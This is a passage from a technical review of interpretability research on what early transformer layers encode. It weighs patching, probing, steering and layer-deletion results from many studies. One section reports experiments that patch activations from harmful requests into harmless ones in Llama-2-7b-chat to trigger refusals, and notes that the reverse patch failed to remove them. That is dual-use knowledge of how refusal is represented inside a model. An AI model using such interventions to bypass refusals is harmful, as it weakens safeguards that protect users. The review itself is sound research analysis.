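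The layer numbers are also approximate. Huan and colleagues blocked attention in five layers at a time, so "around layer 10" refers to layers 8 to 12, which fall on both sides of the end of the first third. They found a similar pattern in later layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. They report the range as layers 13 to 23 in the text but 10 to 20 in a figure caption.

Early layers did have an effect in the perceptron experiment. When Huan and colleagues set the perceptrons around layer 2 to zero, the model often told the truth despite being instructed to lie. The same intervention did much less damage when the instruction was to tell the truth. This doesn't mean that layer 2 encodes an intention to lie, because according to the attention results, the instruction has not yet reached the template tokens at that depth. The early perceptrons may do some general preparation that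 the model needs for lying but not for recalling a fact.

Huan and colleagues attribute basic and "truth-oriented processing" to layers 0 to 10, because activations there point only weakly along the direction they associate with lying. But when they plotted the activations in two dimensions, lying runs became more distinct from truthful ones over layers 4 to 10. The prompts for lying and truthful answers were worded differently, which could explain this early separation. Even so, as with Mohammad and Bayazıt's projections, a weak signal along one direction doesn't rule out a difference that can be read from the activations.

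### An early patch used as a control

In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) used a patch at an early layer as a control, expecting it to have no effect. They studied why models that take speech as input often miss what a speaker's tone conveys. In these models, an audio encoder turns a recording into vectors, and a language model processes them together with a written question, such as whether the speaker sounds happy or sad.

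The donor and recipient runs used recordings of the same speaker saying the same or nearly the same words in different tones. In one pair, the speaker said "He is on the lilo" as a statement and as a question. Peng and Nuchged patched the last position, where the model produces its answer, and measured the change in the log-odds of the two possible answers. They had 214 pairs contrasting questions with statements, and 1,087 for each of two emotional contrasts.

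Patching at layer 1 barely changed the log-odds in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, whose language model has 28 layers, or in Phi-4-multimodal, whose language model has 32. Patching the same position moved the log-odds by 1.15 to 3.38 at layer 26 in Qwen and by 0.47 to 1.80 at layer 25 in Phi-4, always towards the donor's tone.

Peng and Nuchged found that Qwen's language model had information about tone before its first layer, at the positions of the audio. Linear probes on the vectors that Qwen's audio encoder passed to the language model distinguished questions from statements with 81 percent accuracy and identified which of four emotions an actor was expressing with 88 percent accuracy. The same probes on an encoder with random weights scored about 55 and 60 percent. A patch at the last position in layer 1 had no effect because that position had barely begun to collect information from the others. Peng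 and Nuchged did not conclude from this result that layer 1 lacks information about tone.

This shows that early layers can contain information despite a null result there. It doesn't show that they encode semantic features, because tone isn't a property of a sentence's wording or literal meaning. Chaudhury's design is different, but its small early-layer effect likewise doesn't establish that information is missing from those layers.

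Peng and Nuchged also used the layer-1 result to show that swapping activations doesn't change answers by itself. This is a weak test, because swapping two nearly identical vectors can hardly disturb the model. A swap at layer 26 between two recordings with the same tone would be more informative. The best evidence for this in the study is that reversing the direction of the late patches also reversed their effect.

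Another control patched all positions at the later layer. If the patch had replaced everything, each run would have produced its donor's output, and the average changes in the two directions would have been equal and opposite. For questions and statements, the changes were instead +1.15 and −0.18 in Qwen, and +3.19 and +1.65 in Phi-4. The replacement must therefore have been incomplete, perhaps because the paired recordings differed in length and their positions didn't line up.

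### Correct and incorrect answers

*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) reports no effect from patching at any depth, not only in early layers. Marín wrote 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport. The donor run was a question followed by a correct one-token answer, and the recipient run was the same question followed by an incorrect one-token answer. Marín replaced the recipient run's residual stream with the donor run's at the input to one layer at a time, and measured how much this closed the gap in the correct token's logit between the two runs.

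In the 40-layer LLaMA-2 13B, the average effect was about 0 in the early, middle and late layers. In the 32-layer Mistral 7B, it was 0.21 in the middle layers and 0.16 in the late ones. In the 24-layer StableLM-2 1.6B, it was about 1 at every layer, including the first, and averaged 1.38 on one class of questions.

Marín excluded StableLM-2 because patching the first layer recovered the answer and the measured effect exceeded 1, which the paper says a valid patch can't do. It attributes these results to an indexing error that inserted nearly final activations at every layer. It concludes from the other two models that no single layer accounts for how the models treat wrong answers.

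However, the experiment as described should give an effect of exactly 1 at every layer. The two runs differ only in their last token, which earlier positions can't attend to, so patching that position alone has the same result as patching every position, even before the first layer. A correct patch would produce an average near 1, as in StableLM-2, but not 1.38. The results near 0 in LLaMA-2 need explaining.

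Patching early layers may have had little effect because the answers were longer than the paper states. Its sample answers are whole sentences, such as "Drive. You need the car at the car wash." If the models processed sentences like these, the two runs differed at many positions, and patching one of them could easily have had little effect. As it stands, this null result is not usable evidence about early layers.

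The effects also varied widely between questions. In LLaMA-2's middle layers, the mean effect was −0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.97, so the patch moved the logit a long way up or down on many questions. In Mistral, the mean was 0.32 on the 182 questions that required specialist knowledge, with a standard deviation of 0.96. If each question counts once, the standard error of that mean is only about 0.07, so the effect is clearly above 0. Marín discounts the effect because of the spread, but the standard deviation measures how much the effect varies between questions, not how uncertain the mean is.

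Marín leaves open whether the null result means that the mechanism is spread over many layers or that it is in one place the patches missed. Linear probes could distinguish correct from incorrect runs in the same models. In LLaMA-2, their accuracy was no better than guessing before the first layer and peaked at 85 percent about 35 percent of the way through the model. The average patching effect at that depth was about 0.

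## Interventions in which early layers changed behaviour

Patches in early layers can have large effects if they cover the word on which the answer depends. But a large effect can mislead as easily as a null result. It doesn't show that the layer encodes more than surface features, because a vector that encodes only a word's identity is enough to change an answer.

### The word that carries the content

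Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where the 48-layer GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Their method, causal tracing, uses three runs. In the first, the model completes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the second, the researcher adds random noise to the subject's token vectors before the first layer, which makes "Seattle" less likely. In the third, the noise stays, but the researcher restores one vector to its value from the first run:

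indirect effect = *p*(Seattle | noise, one vector restored) − *p*(Seattle | noise)

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points, a patching effect of about 0.47. Restoring the vector at the prompt's last token also worked, but only in late layers. Meng and colleagues call the location at the subject's last token the "early site", although they describe its layers as middle ones. Layer 15 is just inside the first third of the model's 48 layers.

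Meng and colleagues then kept the multilayer perceptrons at the subject's last token in their noisy state and restored the token's vector again. Restoring it at the lowest layers no longer had an effect, while restoring it at higher layers kept most of its effect. So the vector restored at the lowest layers helps because later perceptrons process it. They propose that these perceptrons take in a vector that identifies the subject and add stored facts about that subject. This fits the weak claim, though the experiment can't show that the lowest layers encode nothing beyond the name.

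When a name has several tokens, the vector at its last token must first collect information from the earlier ones. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found a strong effect from the earliest attention layers of the 28-layer GPT-J at the subject's last token, and suggests that the model joins the parts of the name there. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same two sites in four newer models, including two trained to fill in hidden words from the context on both sides.

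Ben Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, asked three 32-layer models questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?" and replaced the vectors at "Italy" with those for "France" from another prompt. In earlier layers this changed the answer to "Paris", but in the last third of the layers the models still answered "Rome". By then, information about the country had probably already reached later positions, so the result doesn't show that late layers at "Italy" fail to encode the country.

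In another experiment, Ben Artzy and Schwartz let the upper layers attend only to the earlier tokens' vectors from some layer *k*. The models answered the capitals questions almost as well as usual when *k* was about halfway up, but Llama-2-7B was close to chance when *k* was 8 or lower. This result fits the weak claim whether the vectors at layer 8 of 32 still lacked something the answer needed or held it in a format that the upper layers couldn't read.

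### A refusal signal at an unrelated token

*Refusal mechanisms* reports initial experiments on the 32-layer Llama-2-7b-chat that extend the pattern to harmful requests. The researchers wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests of the form "Tell me how to make a bomb" and "Tell me how to make a pie". They patched vectors from harmful requests into harmless ones and measured the logit of "Sorry" minus that of "Sure".

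Their heat map of layers and positions shows that patching has strong effects at the object word in early layers and at the last token in late layers. The researchers found neither surprising. Patching "bomb" over "pie" before the first layer is the same as typing "bomb", so the early effect at that word is not evidence that early layers recognise harm.

Patches also had an effect in a third, unexpected region: layers 5 to 15 at an opening bracket in the template marker that follows the request. Patching the bracket's vector at layer 9 made the model refuse, but it still referred to the pie, declining to explain "how to make a pie or any other harmful or illegal item". The bracket is the same token in both runs, so its two vectors can differ only in what attention has brought in from the object word.

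This is better evidence for an intent-related feature in the first third of a model than anything at the object word, but it isn't conclusive. The vector may encode that the request is harmful, or it may contain a copy of the word "bomb" that later layers use to detect the harm. In either case, the model would have refused and still mentioned the pie, because the patch didn't change the vectors at "pie".

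The effect also depended on the direction of the patch. Patching the outputs of six attention heads in layers 5 to 10 from harmful requests into harmless ones was alone enough to make the model refuse or hedge. The reverse patch didn't stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and neither did disabling the heads. A study that tried only the reverse patch would have reported another null result for early layers.

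### Exchanging layers between a base model and its tuned version

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock patched between base models and their tuned versions, as Chaudhury did, but found large effects in early layers. Laubrock had six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their tuned versions, classify German chat messages, newspaper articles and summaries of textbook chapters as written by a human or an AI. The measure, *d*′, is positive if a model favours the answer "AI" more for AI texts than for human ones, 0 if it doesn't distinguish them, and negative if it favours "AI" more for human texts. Tuning lowered *d*′ by 0.34 on average.

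To find where the change arose, Laubrock used 238 textbook summaries and two 32-layer models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. Laubrock patched in both directions between each base model and its supervised fine-tuned version, at 12 layers ranging from layer 2 to layer 32. Each patch covered the instruction before the text, the text itself, the question after it, the final token, or every position.

The base version of OLMo 2 had a *d*′ of −0.12 and the tuned version −0.50. When the base model received the tuned model's vectors at every position of layer 6, its *d*′ fell to −0.48:

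effect = (−0.48 + 0.12) / (−0.50 + 0.12) ≈ 0.95

Within a single model, patching all positions has an effect of 1 by construction. Here the remaining 26 layers kept the base model's weights, so the effect was not fixed in advance. Six tuned layers were enough to make the base model judge about as badly as the tuned one. Chaudhury's null result for early layers therefore does not hold for tuning in general, though the two studies used different models and tasks.

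The instruction tokens alone transferred 34 to 48 percent of the difference at layers 6 to 10. These tokens come before the text and can't attend to it, so their vectors are the same whichever text follows and can't contain information about who wrote it. They must have changed how the model handled the text or the question. This is a clear case of early vectors affecting a judgment without encoding the property being judged.

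Vectors at the text's own tokens had no effect at any layer in OLMo 2. In Apertus, they transferred 22 to 46 percent of the difference into the base model at layers 2 to 12, and none from layer 14 on. From layer 14 on, the positions after the text carried the difference in both models.

The size of these effects is uncertain because the models were close to chance on this task, where a small disturbance can reorder the texts. In Apertus, combining only the first tuned layer with the base model's other layers raised *d*′ to 0.73, higher than in both the base model (0.43) and the tuned one (−0.04). As a control, Laubrock combined layers in the same way for true-or-false questions about assorted facts, and the combined models performed about as well as the original ones. But the models were well above chance on those questions, so the control doesn't rule out disruption on the near-chance task.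 On the chat messages, the first eight tuned layers did not reproduce the effect of tuning in either model.

Authorship is also a poor test of whether early layers encode meaning. Classifiers that used only word frequencies separated the texts at least as well as the probes did, so the models could have distinguished the texts by surface features.

### Judging statements that contain "not"

In Laubrock's second task, which involves meaning more directly, the models judged whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. This requires knowing about the city and attending to the word "not". Probes on the base models of OLMo 2 and Apertus identified the true statements perfectly, but the models themselves answered poorly. Tuning largely or completely corrected their answers.

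These are the shares of the repair that the tuned OLMo 2's vectors transferred to its base model, at selected layers of 32:

| Patched tokens | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 14 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Tokens after the statement | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

The repair appears first at the statement's tokens and then moves to the tokens after it, as in the handovers described earlier. Laubrock also put the statement before the question, so that the statement's vectors couldn't depend on the task, and the effect at the statement persisted. Tuning had therefore changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement. Most of that change took effect at layer 12, just past the first third of the model's layers.

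In Apertus the repair came earlier. Patching the tokens after the statement transferred 46 percent of the repair at layer 6 and 96 percent at layer 10, both within the first third of the layers. But every statement in the set contained "not", and the base model of Apertus ranked true and false statements the wrong way round, as if the word were absent. The patched vectors might therefore have carried only a signal to reverse the judgment, which the presence of "not" would be enough to produce, so the result does not establish that layer 10 already encodes whether the statement is true.

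Using donor vectors from a different negated statement would help distinguish these explanations. A general signal to reverse the judgment would still repair the answer, while a vector that encoded the truth of one particular statement would push the model towards the donor's answer. A result from Gemma 3 12B, which has 48 layers, is some evidence for a general signal. At layer 16, the instruction and question before the statement accounted for 90 percent of the repair, and those tokens can't encode the truth of a statement that comes after them. This result is less secure than the others because the base model seldom answered "True" or "False".

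### Gender-associated phrasing

The largest reported shifts from early patches come from *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026). The study used GPT-4 to rewrite real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. One style had more of the features sociolinguists associate with women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we", while the other was more direct. Models tended to give plainer, less formal replies to the first style.

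Van Koevering and Field then took 1,034 pairs of requests and patched vectors from the direct version into the other version in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. They measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions *P* and *Q* is:

KL(*P*, *Q*) = sum over tokens of *P*(token) × log(*P*(token) / *Q*(token))

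The mean divergence was between 6.4 and 6.6 in layers 0 to 7, then fell to 5.9 at layer 15 and 5.4 at layer 22. Van Koevering and Field conclude that the early layers contribute most to the effect of phrasing.

However, they measured only the KL divergence between the patched output and the recipient's original output, which rises whether the output moves towards the donor's or turns into nonsense. Suppose the recipient's reply would begin "I'd be happy to help" and the donor's would begin "Subject:". A patch that made the model begin with a stray comma could score as high as one that made it begin with "Subject:". The patching effect used elsewhere partly avoids this problem because it measures movement along the line from recipient to donor.

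Disruption is a serious possibility because the paired requests can differ greatly in length. In one example, the two versions of a request for a sailing instructor's cover letter have 64 and 18 words. The paper doesn't specify which positions the patches covered or how the researchers aligned them. Copying vectors by position would put many of them next to unrelated words. The decline in divergence with depth also suggests that the patches didn't replace everything, since a complete replacement would give the same divergence at every layer.

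The study would need more measurements to separate the two explanations. The divergence between the two unpatched outputs would show how large a shift to expect, and the divergence between the patched output and the donor's would show whether the patch moved the output toward the donor's. Patching from an unrelated request in the same style as the recipient would show how much damage a swap does when the style doesn't change. Without these, a divergence that is about a sixth lower at layer 22 than at layer 0 could just mean that early damage has more layers to spread through.

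Van Koevering and Field also steered the model at layer 5, along the direction that separates the two styles. Moderate steering one way produced more hedging, but equally strong steering the other way broke the formatting, and stronger steering made the model repeat single words. The hedging is some evidence of a specific effect, but hedges and tag questions are properties of wording, so even a fully controlled version of this result would be compatible with the strong claim.

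### An early route that carries only a digit

In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) tested what an early layer passes on, as well as whether it matters. They trained 10-layer transformers, with layers numbered from 0, to find a digit of a number written in another base. Given a number *N*, a base *B* and a digit position *D*, the model must output:

answer = floor(*N* / *B*^*D*) mod *B*

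For *N* = 255, *B* = 16 and *D* = 0, the answer is 15. Three separately trained models averaged 99.8 percent accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases that were not in the training data.

The formula suggests a sequence of steps, and linear probes seemed to find them. At the token for *D*, the probes recovered *B*^*D* almost perfectly at layer 0 and *N* / *B*^*D* with an *R*² of 0.96 at layer 2. Probes could already decode some of this information in untrained models.

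Darade and Thorat then stopped the answer positions from attending to the *D* token in some layers. Blocking layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.8 percent, and blocking layers 2 to 9 reduced it only to 91 percent. Blocking layer 1 as well reduced it to 35 percent. The model could work without access to this token in most of the later layers, but only if layer 1 still had access.

The researchers confirmed that layer 1 matters by replacing what the answer positions read from the *D* token with what they would have read in a run with a different *D*. Doing this in layer 1 alone made the models give that run's answer 68 percent of the time on average, but only 43 percent in one of the three.

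The last step was to find out what the route carries. Darade and Thorat patched it in every layer, using donors that differed from the recipient in only one of the three inputs:

| Input that differed in the donor | Recipient's answer (%) | Donor's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Number *N* | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Base *B* | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Digit position *D* | 0.0 | 99.8 |

Changing *N* or *B* in the donor never changed the answer, so the answer positions were not reading *N* / *B*^*D* from this token. The early route strongly controlled the answer, but it passed on the digit itself, a surface feature. The more complex quantities could be decoded at the same token, but the model didn't use them there.

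This model is small and was trained on one arithmetic task, so the results don't establish what early layers of language models pass on. But researchers could use the same method to find out. By varying one property of the donor at a time, they can identify the information behind an effect, which a single contrast between "bomb" and "pie" can't do.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers, or swapped two neighbouring layers. The models usually kept 72 to 95 percent of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. But deleting the first layer, or swapping it with the second, made every model spread its probability over a great many tokens.

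Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer extends the step that turns tokens into vectors. They propose that the next few layers join tokens into words and names, a process they call detokenization. In the 32-layer Pythia 2.8B, they found an attention head in layer 2 that seems to do this. When the last four tokens of a text made up one word, such as "refurbishments", the head attended from the word's final token mostly to its first. It didn't do so when the tokens were unrelated. Attention in early layers also went mostly to nearby tokens, as expected if those layers assemble words.

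The role this proposal gives early layers is hard to classify. That four fragments spell "refurbishments" is a surface feature, because it concerns wording. But a model probably has to join the fragments before it can represent the word's meaning, and it could begin to represent that meaning in the same layers. Bogdan's probes recovered properties of objects best at layers 2 to 7 of 28, where this joining would happen. The attention pattern shows that information moves from one fragment to another, but it doesn't show what the resulting vector encodes.

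Deleting a transformer's first layer damages the model's performance, which shows that the layer is needed but not whether it encodes only surface features. The later layers learned to work on vectors that had passed through the first one. Without it, they receive input unlike anything in training, and they would fail whether the missing layer had dealt with spelling, grammar or meaning.

A layer can also encode meaning even if the model works well without it. Removing a middle layer does little harm to a model's performance, yet probes often read meaning best from middle layers. Lad and colleagues found that probes for whether a word has the same sense in two sentences performed best there. They suggest that several paths through the model contribute to the same output, so the others can make up for the loss of one.

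### Which layers feed later computation

Accuracy after a deletion doesn't distinguish a layer that later layers build on from one that adjusts the output directly. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, separated these by skipping one layer of the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B and measuring how much each later layer's contribution to the residual stream changed:

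relative change = |contribution after the skip − original contribution| / |original contribution|

Csordás and colleagues skipped individual layers and measured how much later layers' contributions changed. They mostly used ten mathematical word problems and took the largest change across tokens and problems. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later contributions a great deal, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less, even though it affected next-token prediction about as much. When they skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones, most layers in the second half had almost no influence.

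Early layers therefore produce much of what the rest of the model uses, including what it passes between tokens. This makes it hard to argue that a null patch shows early layers are unimportant. It doesn't show whether early layers supply a list of words or something closer to the words' meaning.

The next-token predictions that Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) read from early layers in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* don't establish that those layers hold only a list of words. The team used existing linear maps, one for each layer, that translate the layer's vectors into a prediction of the next token. In the 32-layer Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction after the first layer was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75 percent of the time, compared with about a third of the time at the end. Gupta and colleagues attribute these early predictions, most of which later changed, to a lack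 of context in early layers. But each map was trained only to predict the model's final output, so it can miss information about the text that doesn't yet point to a particular next word. It also reads only the position where the prediction is made, and in early layers there has been little opportunity for information from other positions to reach it.

Their patching experiment shows the same limit. They copied the vector at the answer position from a question about a review's sentiment into a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when they patched early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched later ones. An early patch at the answer position therefore did not transfer even the task, although the words specifying it were in the prompt from the start.

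## Experiments that probe and intervene on the same layers

Researchers can check whether a patch with no effect means that a layer lacks some information by running a probe and an intervention on the same layer, position and texts. If the probe succeeds and the intervention has no effect, it is wrong to conclude from the null result that the layer doesn't encode the information. Khan and colleagues found such a case in Laya, but with option names, which are surface features. It is not yet known whether the same happens with meaning and intent.

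Probing and intervention results from the same layer are only comparable if both methods target the same information. For example, a probe might distinguish blunt messages from kind ones by their length alone. If patching that layer then has no effect, that result doesn't show whether the layer encodes the writer's intent.

### Recognition or criticism

Kwon used both methods on 60 pairs of messages, each pair about a different object, like the birdhouse pair described earlier. The two messages in a pair end in the same words, but one sender wants recognition and the other wants criticism. The probe reads the last position before the model begins its reply and has to identify the intent in new phrasings.

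A classifier that used only word counts scored 48 percent on the held-out phrasings, no better than guessing. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 36 layers, the probe scored 74 percent at layer 6, 94 percent at layer 18 and 100 percent at layer 24. When Kwon shuffled the labels ten times, the best scores at those layers were between 56 and 61 percent.

Kwon also ran a deliberately leaky version, in which the two intents were expressed in different words and the same phrasings appeared in training and testing. The probe scored 100 percent at every layer, so at layer 6 the controls removed 26 points that it had gained from wording. The harmfulness probes that scored close to 100 percent in the first few layers had no such controls.

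The remaining 74 percent is harder to explain. The word-count classifier treats "flaws" and "problems" as unrelated, whereas a model's vectors for them are probably similar, so the probe may have detected the meaning of single words. It may also have detected the presence of a request, because only the messages asking for criticism contain an instruction ("Be blunt"). A third possible explanation, and the only one that involves a surface feature, is a consistent difference in length or punctuation, which would carry over to new phrasings without affecting word counts.

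Kwon tested the second explanation with messages that all contained a request, such as "please just celebrate this with me". Probes still scored 89 to 100 percent in four models, against 69 percent for word counts. But those probes were on layers halfway through the models or later, so the presence of a request could still explain the result at layer 6.

For the intervention, Kwon took the weights of the probe at a given layer as a direction and added it to the last position while the model wrote its reply. The measure was the percentage of the 60 people wanting recognition who got a reply without unrequested feedback. These are the results, with 95 percent intervals in brackets:

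| Model and layer | Probe accuracy (%) | Replies without feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, no steering | – | 65 (53–77) |
| Layer 11 of 36 | 76 | 60 (47–73) |
| Layer 24 of 36 | 100 | 67 (55–78) |
| Layer 28 of 36 | 99 | 100 (100–100) |
| Layer 33 of 36 | 98 | 88 (80–95) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no steering | – | 57 (43–70) |
| Layer 10 of 32 | 99 | 77 (65–87) |
| Layer 14 of 32 | 100 | 83 (73–93) |
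| Layer 21 of 32 | 100 | 85 (75–93) |
| Layer 27 of 32 | 100 | 87 (78–95) |

At layer 24 of Qwen, the probe identified the sender's intent perfectly, but steering had almost no effect. The steering test used 60 messages, so it could have missed an effect of up to about 19 points, but not one as large as the 35 points at layer 28. The model therefore represents the sender's intent by layer 24, though the steering result alone might have suggested that it does so only in later layers.

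Layer 24 is two thirds of the way through the model, so this result is evidence about the inference in general rather than about early layers. Kwon did not steer at layer 6, so layer 11 is the only steering test in the first third of Qwen. The mismatch there is the same as at layer 24, with steering having no detectable effect, but the probe was less accurate, at 76 percent.

In Llama, by contrast, steering at layer 10 probably did reduce unrequested feedback. Kwon counts layer 10 as a layer where steering doesn't yet work, because its interval overlaps the one for unsteered replies. But two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the estimates is statistically significant. The difference here is 20 points, with a 95 percent interval of about 4 to 36 if the two sets of replies are treated as independent.

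Layer 10 of 32 is within the first third, and the probe there scored 99 percent on unfamiliar phrasings. This is the strongest evidence so far that an early layer encodes an intent-related feature, although the version in which every message contained a request didn't cover this layer either. The steering effect is less certain than the probe result. When Kwon steered Llama at layer 19 and scored short replies, random directions of the same size changed the replies as much as the learned direction did. There was no such comparison at layer 10.

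### What the steering measured

A vector added at layer 11 of 36 passes through 25 more layers, which may dilute it or offset it through self-repair. One added at layer 28 passes through only eight. Kwon acknowledges that steering might generally work better at later layers, whatever the feature. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with a feature that the model already acts on. If early steering failed for that feature too, the gap between the probe and steering results would not be specific to intents that the model ignores.

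*Function vectors as a model diffing tool*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers some evidence that the gap between the layer where a probe reads a feature and the layer where the model depends on it varies by feature. The gap is about six layers for personality traits, but there is no gap for syntax.

It is also uncertain how specific the steering effect is to intent. At layer 30 of Qwen, steering towards criticism produced feedback in 17 of 24 replies and steering towards recognition in 3, a difference of 14. Steering along 48 random directions produced differences of up to 13. When people asked for criticism, steering towards recognition at the strength that worked also cut the share of replies with feedback from 77 to 7 percent in one Qwen model and from 80 to 12 percent in another.

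Kwon argues that the direction still represents intent, because it is almost perpendicular to the one that separates replies with feedback from replies without it. This is reasonable, but a vector that only suppressed feedback would have scored just as well on the main measure.

Steering failed altogether for a different pair of intents, in which people describing a difficulty want either support or practical help. They don't state which they want, so the model has to infer it from context. Probes identified the intent with 71 to 86 percent accuracy in six models, compared with 57 percent for word counts. But in the two models that Kwon steered, random directions changed the replies as much as the learned direction did. A probe can therefore detect an intent even when steering along the probe's direction doesn't control it.

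### Directions for reading and directions for writing

One reason for such failures is that the best direction for reading a feature may be a poor one for changing it. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers:

activation = (*y* + *z*, *z*)

Here the two numbers are *y* + *z* and *z*, where *y* is 1 if the sender wants recognition and −1 if the sender wants criticism, and *z* varies widely for unrelated reasons. Subtracting the second number from the first gives *y* exactly, so an ideal probe has the weights (1, −1). Suppose the later layers use the sum of the two numbers, *y* + 2*z*. If the sender's intent changes from criticism to recognition, the sum rises by 2, so the later layers respond to intent. But adding any multiple of (1, −1) leaves the sum unchanged. Steering along the probe's direction would therefore give a null result, even though intent is decodable and causally affects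 the later layers.

In this example, the difference between the average activations for the two intents would work, because it is (2, 0), which raises the sum. But it isn't always the better choice. In Qwen, Kwon found that the difference of averages failed at layer 24, where it tended to make unrequested feedback more common, whereas the probe's weights worked at layer 30. Both the direction and the layer changed, so we can't tell from this comparison which mattered.

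In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested how often the direction a linear probe uses to read a variable can also be used to change the model's answer. The study covers six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points during training. The probe could read the variable almost perfectly in every model at every point. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training point, adding the probe's direction to the residual stream changed the model's answer no more than adding random directions of the same size.

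Xun concludes that information becomes readable during training before it becomes causal. Xun compares stages of training at one chosen place in each model, so the results don't show how early and late layers differ. The variable was also readable after only 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, when the models had learned little, which suggests that the probe could rely on something close to the wording of the prompts. The null results still call for caution in research on early layers, because a researcher who steers only along a probe's direction could easily miss information that the model uses.

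Patching partly avoids this problem because it inserts a difference the model itself produced. In the two-number example, patching from a recognition message into a criticism message with the same *z* would change the first number by 2, just as a real change of intent would.

### A partner's expertise

*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) combines probing with patching and reports the pattern in its title, which the received view would not predict. The study used conversations about how to plan research between characters played by a language model, with four levels of expertise. The model under study had to infer its partner's expertise gradually over several turns. Probes identified the level best in early layers, and their accuracy fell to near chance before the middle of the network.

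The researchers then inserted the difference between expertise levels at various depths and measured how much of it reached a fixed readout in a late layer. Inserting it at the depth where the probe did best barely changed the readout. When they inserted the same difference past the midpoint, almost all of it reached the readout, an effect more than ten times as large. The transition appeared at the same early layer in a control that used a random difference matched for content and in a diagnostic that didn't use a probe.

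Taken at face value, this is a direct counterexample to the inference from null patches, because patching has the least effect at the layers where the probe is most accurate. It would also contradict the strong claim if the probe detects expertise and not just the vocabulary associated with it. An expert planning an experiment is likely to use technical terms that a novice would not, and word identity is easy to decode from early layers.

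The expertise probe's accuracy peaks early and falls towards the middle layers, which suggests that the early probe relied on vocabulary. Rizwan and colleagues found a similar pattern for token identity, whereas Kwon's probe improved with depth once the experiment removed wording cues. A second attribute in the expertise study, which the conversation fixed from the start, stayed decodable throughout. The fall in accuracy is therefore not a general failure of probes in later layers, but this doesn't show what information the early probe used.

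In other settings, probes can decode expertise from deeper layers. In *Pro or average Joe?*, another LessWrong post, a probe at layer 16 of the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B-IT distinguished experts from novices with 88 percent accuracy. It was trained and tested on prompts that a language model wrote to sound like an expert or a novice, so it may also have relied on vocabulary. According to the post, single prompts of this kind are much easier to classify than real conversations.

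A researcher could test whether a probe tracks understanding or vocabulary by rewriting an expert's messages in plain words and a novice's in technical ones, without changing what either person understands. A probe that followed vocabulary would swap its answers, as most of the harmfulness probes in Wang and colleagues' study did with harmless rewrites.

The patching result also needs careful interpretation because the experiment measured an internal readout rather than the model's written output. An early patch could change the model's explanations, for instance by making them simpler, without changing that readout. Late patches could also look stronger for any kind of information, because a difference inserted close to the readout passes through fewer layers where it could be lost. The random control guards against some of this.

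The probe could hardly find expertise in the model's ordinary activations past the midpoint, so inserting the difference in those layers may create a state that seldom occurs naturally. If so, the result would show that later layers can pass on such a difference, not that they normally act on one. The study, presented as an initial demonstration, used one model and artificial conversations.

Even if vocabulary explains the whole early peak, the patching argument fails in this model. The early activations contained a readable difference between experts and novices, but inserting that difference had almost no effect on the readout.

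### Comparing the peaks of two curves

*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) compared decodability and influence across all layers of three models. The texts were questions about people of different social groups, in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. In one example, a grandson struggles with a phone app, and the question is who was uncomfortable using the phone. The probe classified whether the text ended with the correct answer, here the grandson, or the stereotyped one, the grandfather.

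Probes were most accurate at layer 15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and between layers 21 and 23 in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which have 36 and 42 layers. Estimated influence on the output peaked at the final layer in all three, so the two peaks were 36 to 53 percent of the model's depth apart. Tumurchuluun and colleagues stress that they compared peaks, not the layers where each signal first appeared. In Llama, probe accuracy began to rise around layer 8 and influence became detectable at layer 11, so the starting points were much closer together than the peaks.

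The late peak in influence may be partly due to the method. To save computation, Tumurchuluun and colleagues used the formula for small changes given earlier, *g* · *d*, to estimate the effect of patching each layer instead of running a separate patch for each one. This estimate is nearly exact after the final layer, where little computation remains, but it can be far off after an early layer, because a large change then passes through many nonlinear steps.

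If the estimates covered every position, the true effect of a complete patch would be the same at every layer, so any rise across layers would come only from the approximation. If they covered fewer positions, part of the rise could be real. In both cases, a low estimate for an early layer is weaker evidence than a null result from an actual patch.

The two methods also used different contrasts. The probe compared two endings of the same text, whereas one of the patching comparisons added or removed the sentence with the evidence. The study therefore gives only a rough comparison of how probing and patching results change across layers. It doesn't show that the same information was decodable at a layer but had no causal effect there.

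### Influence without a readable answer

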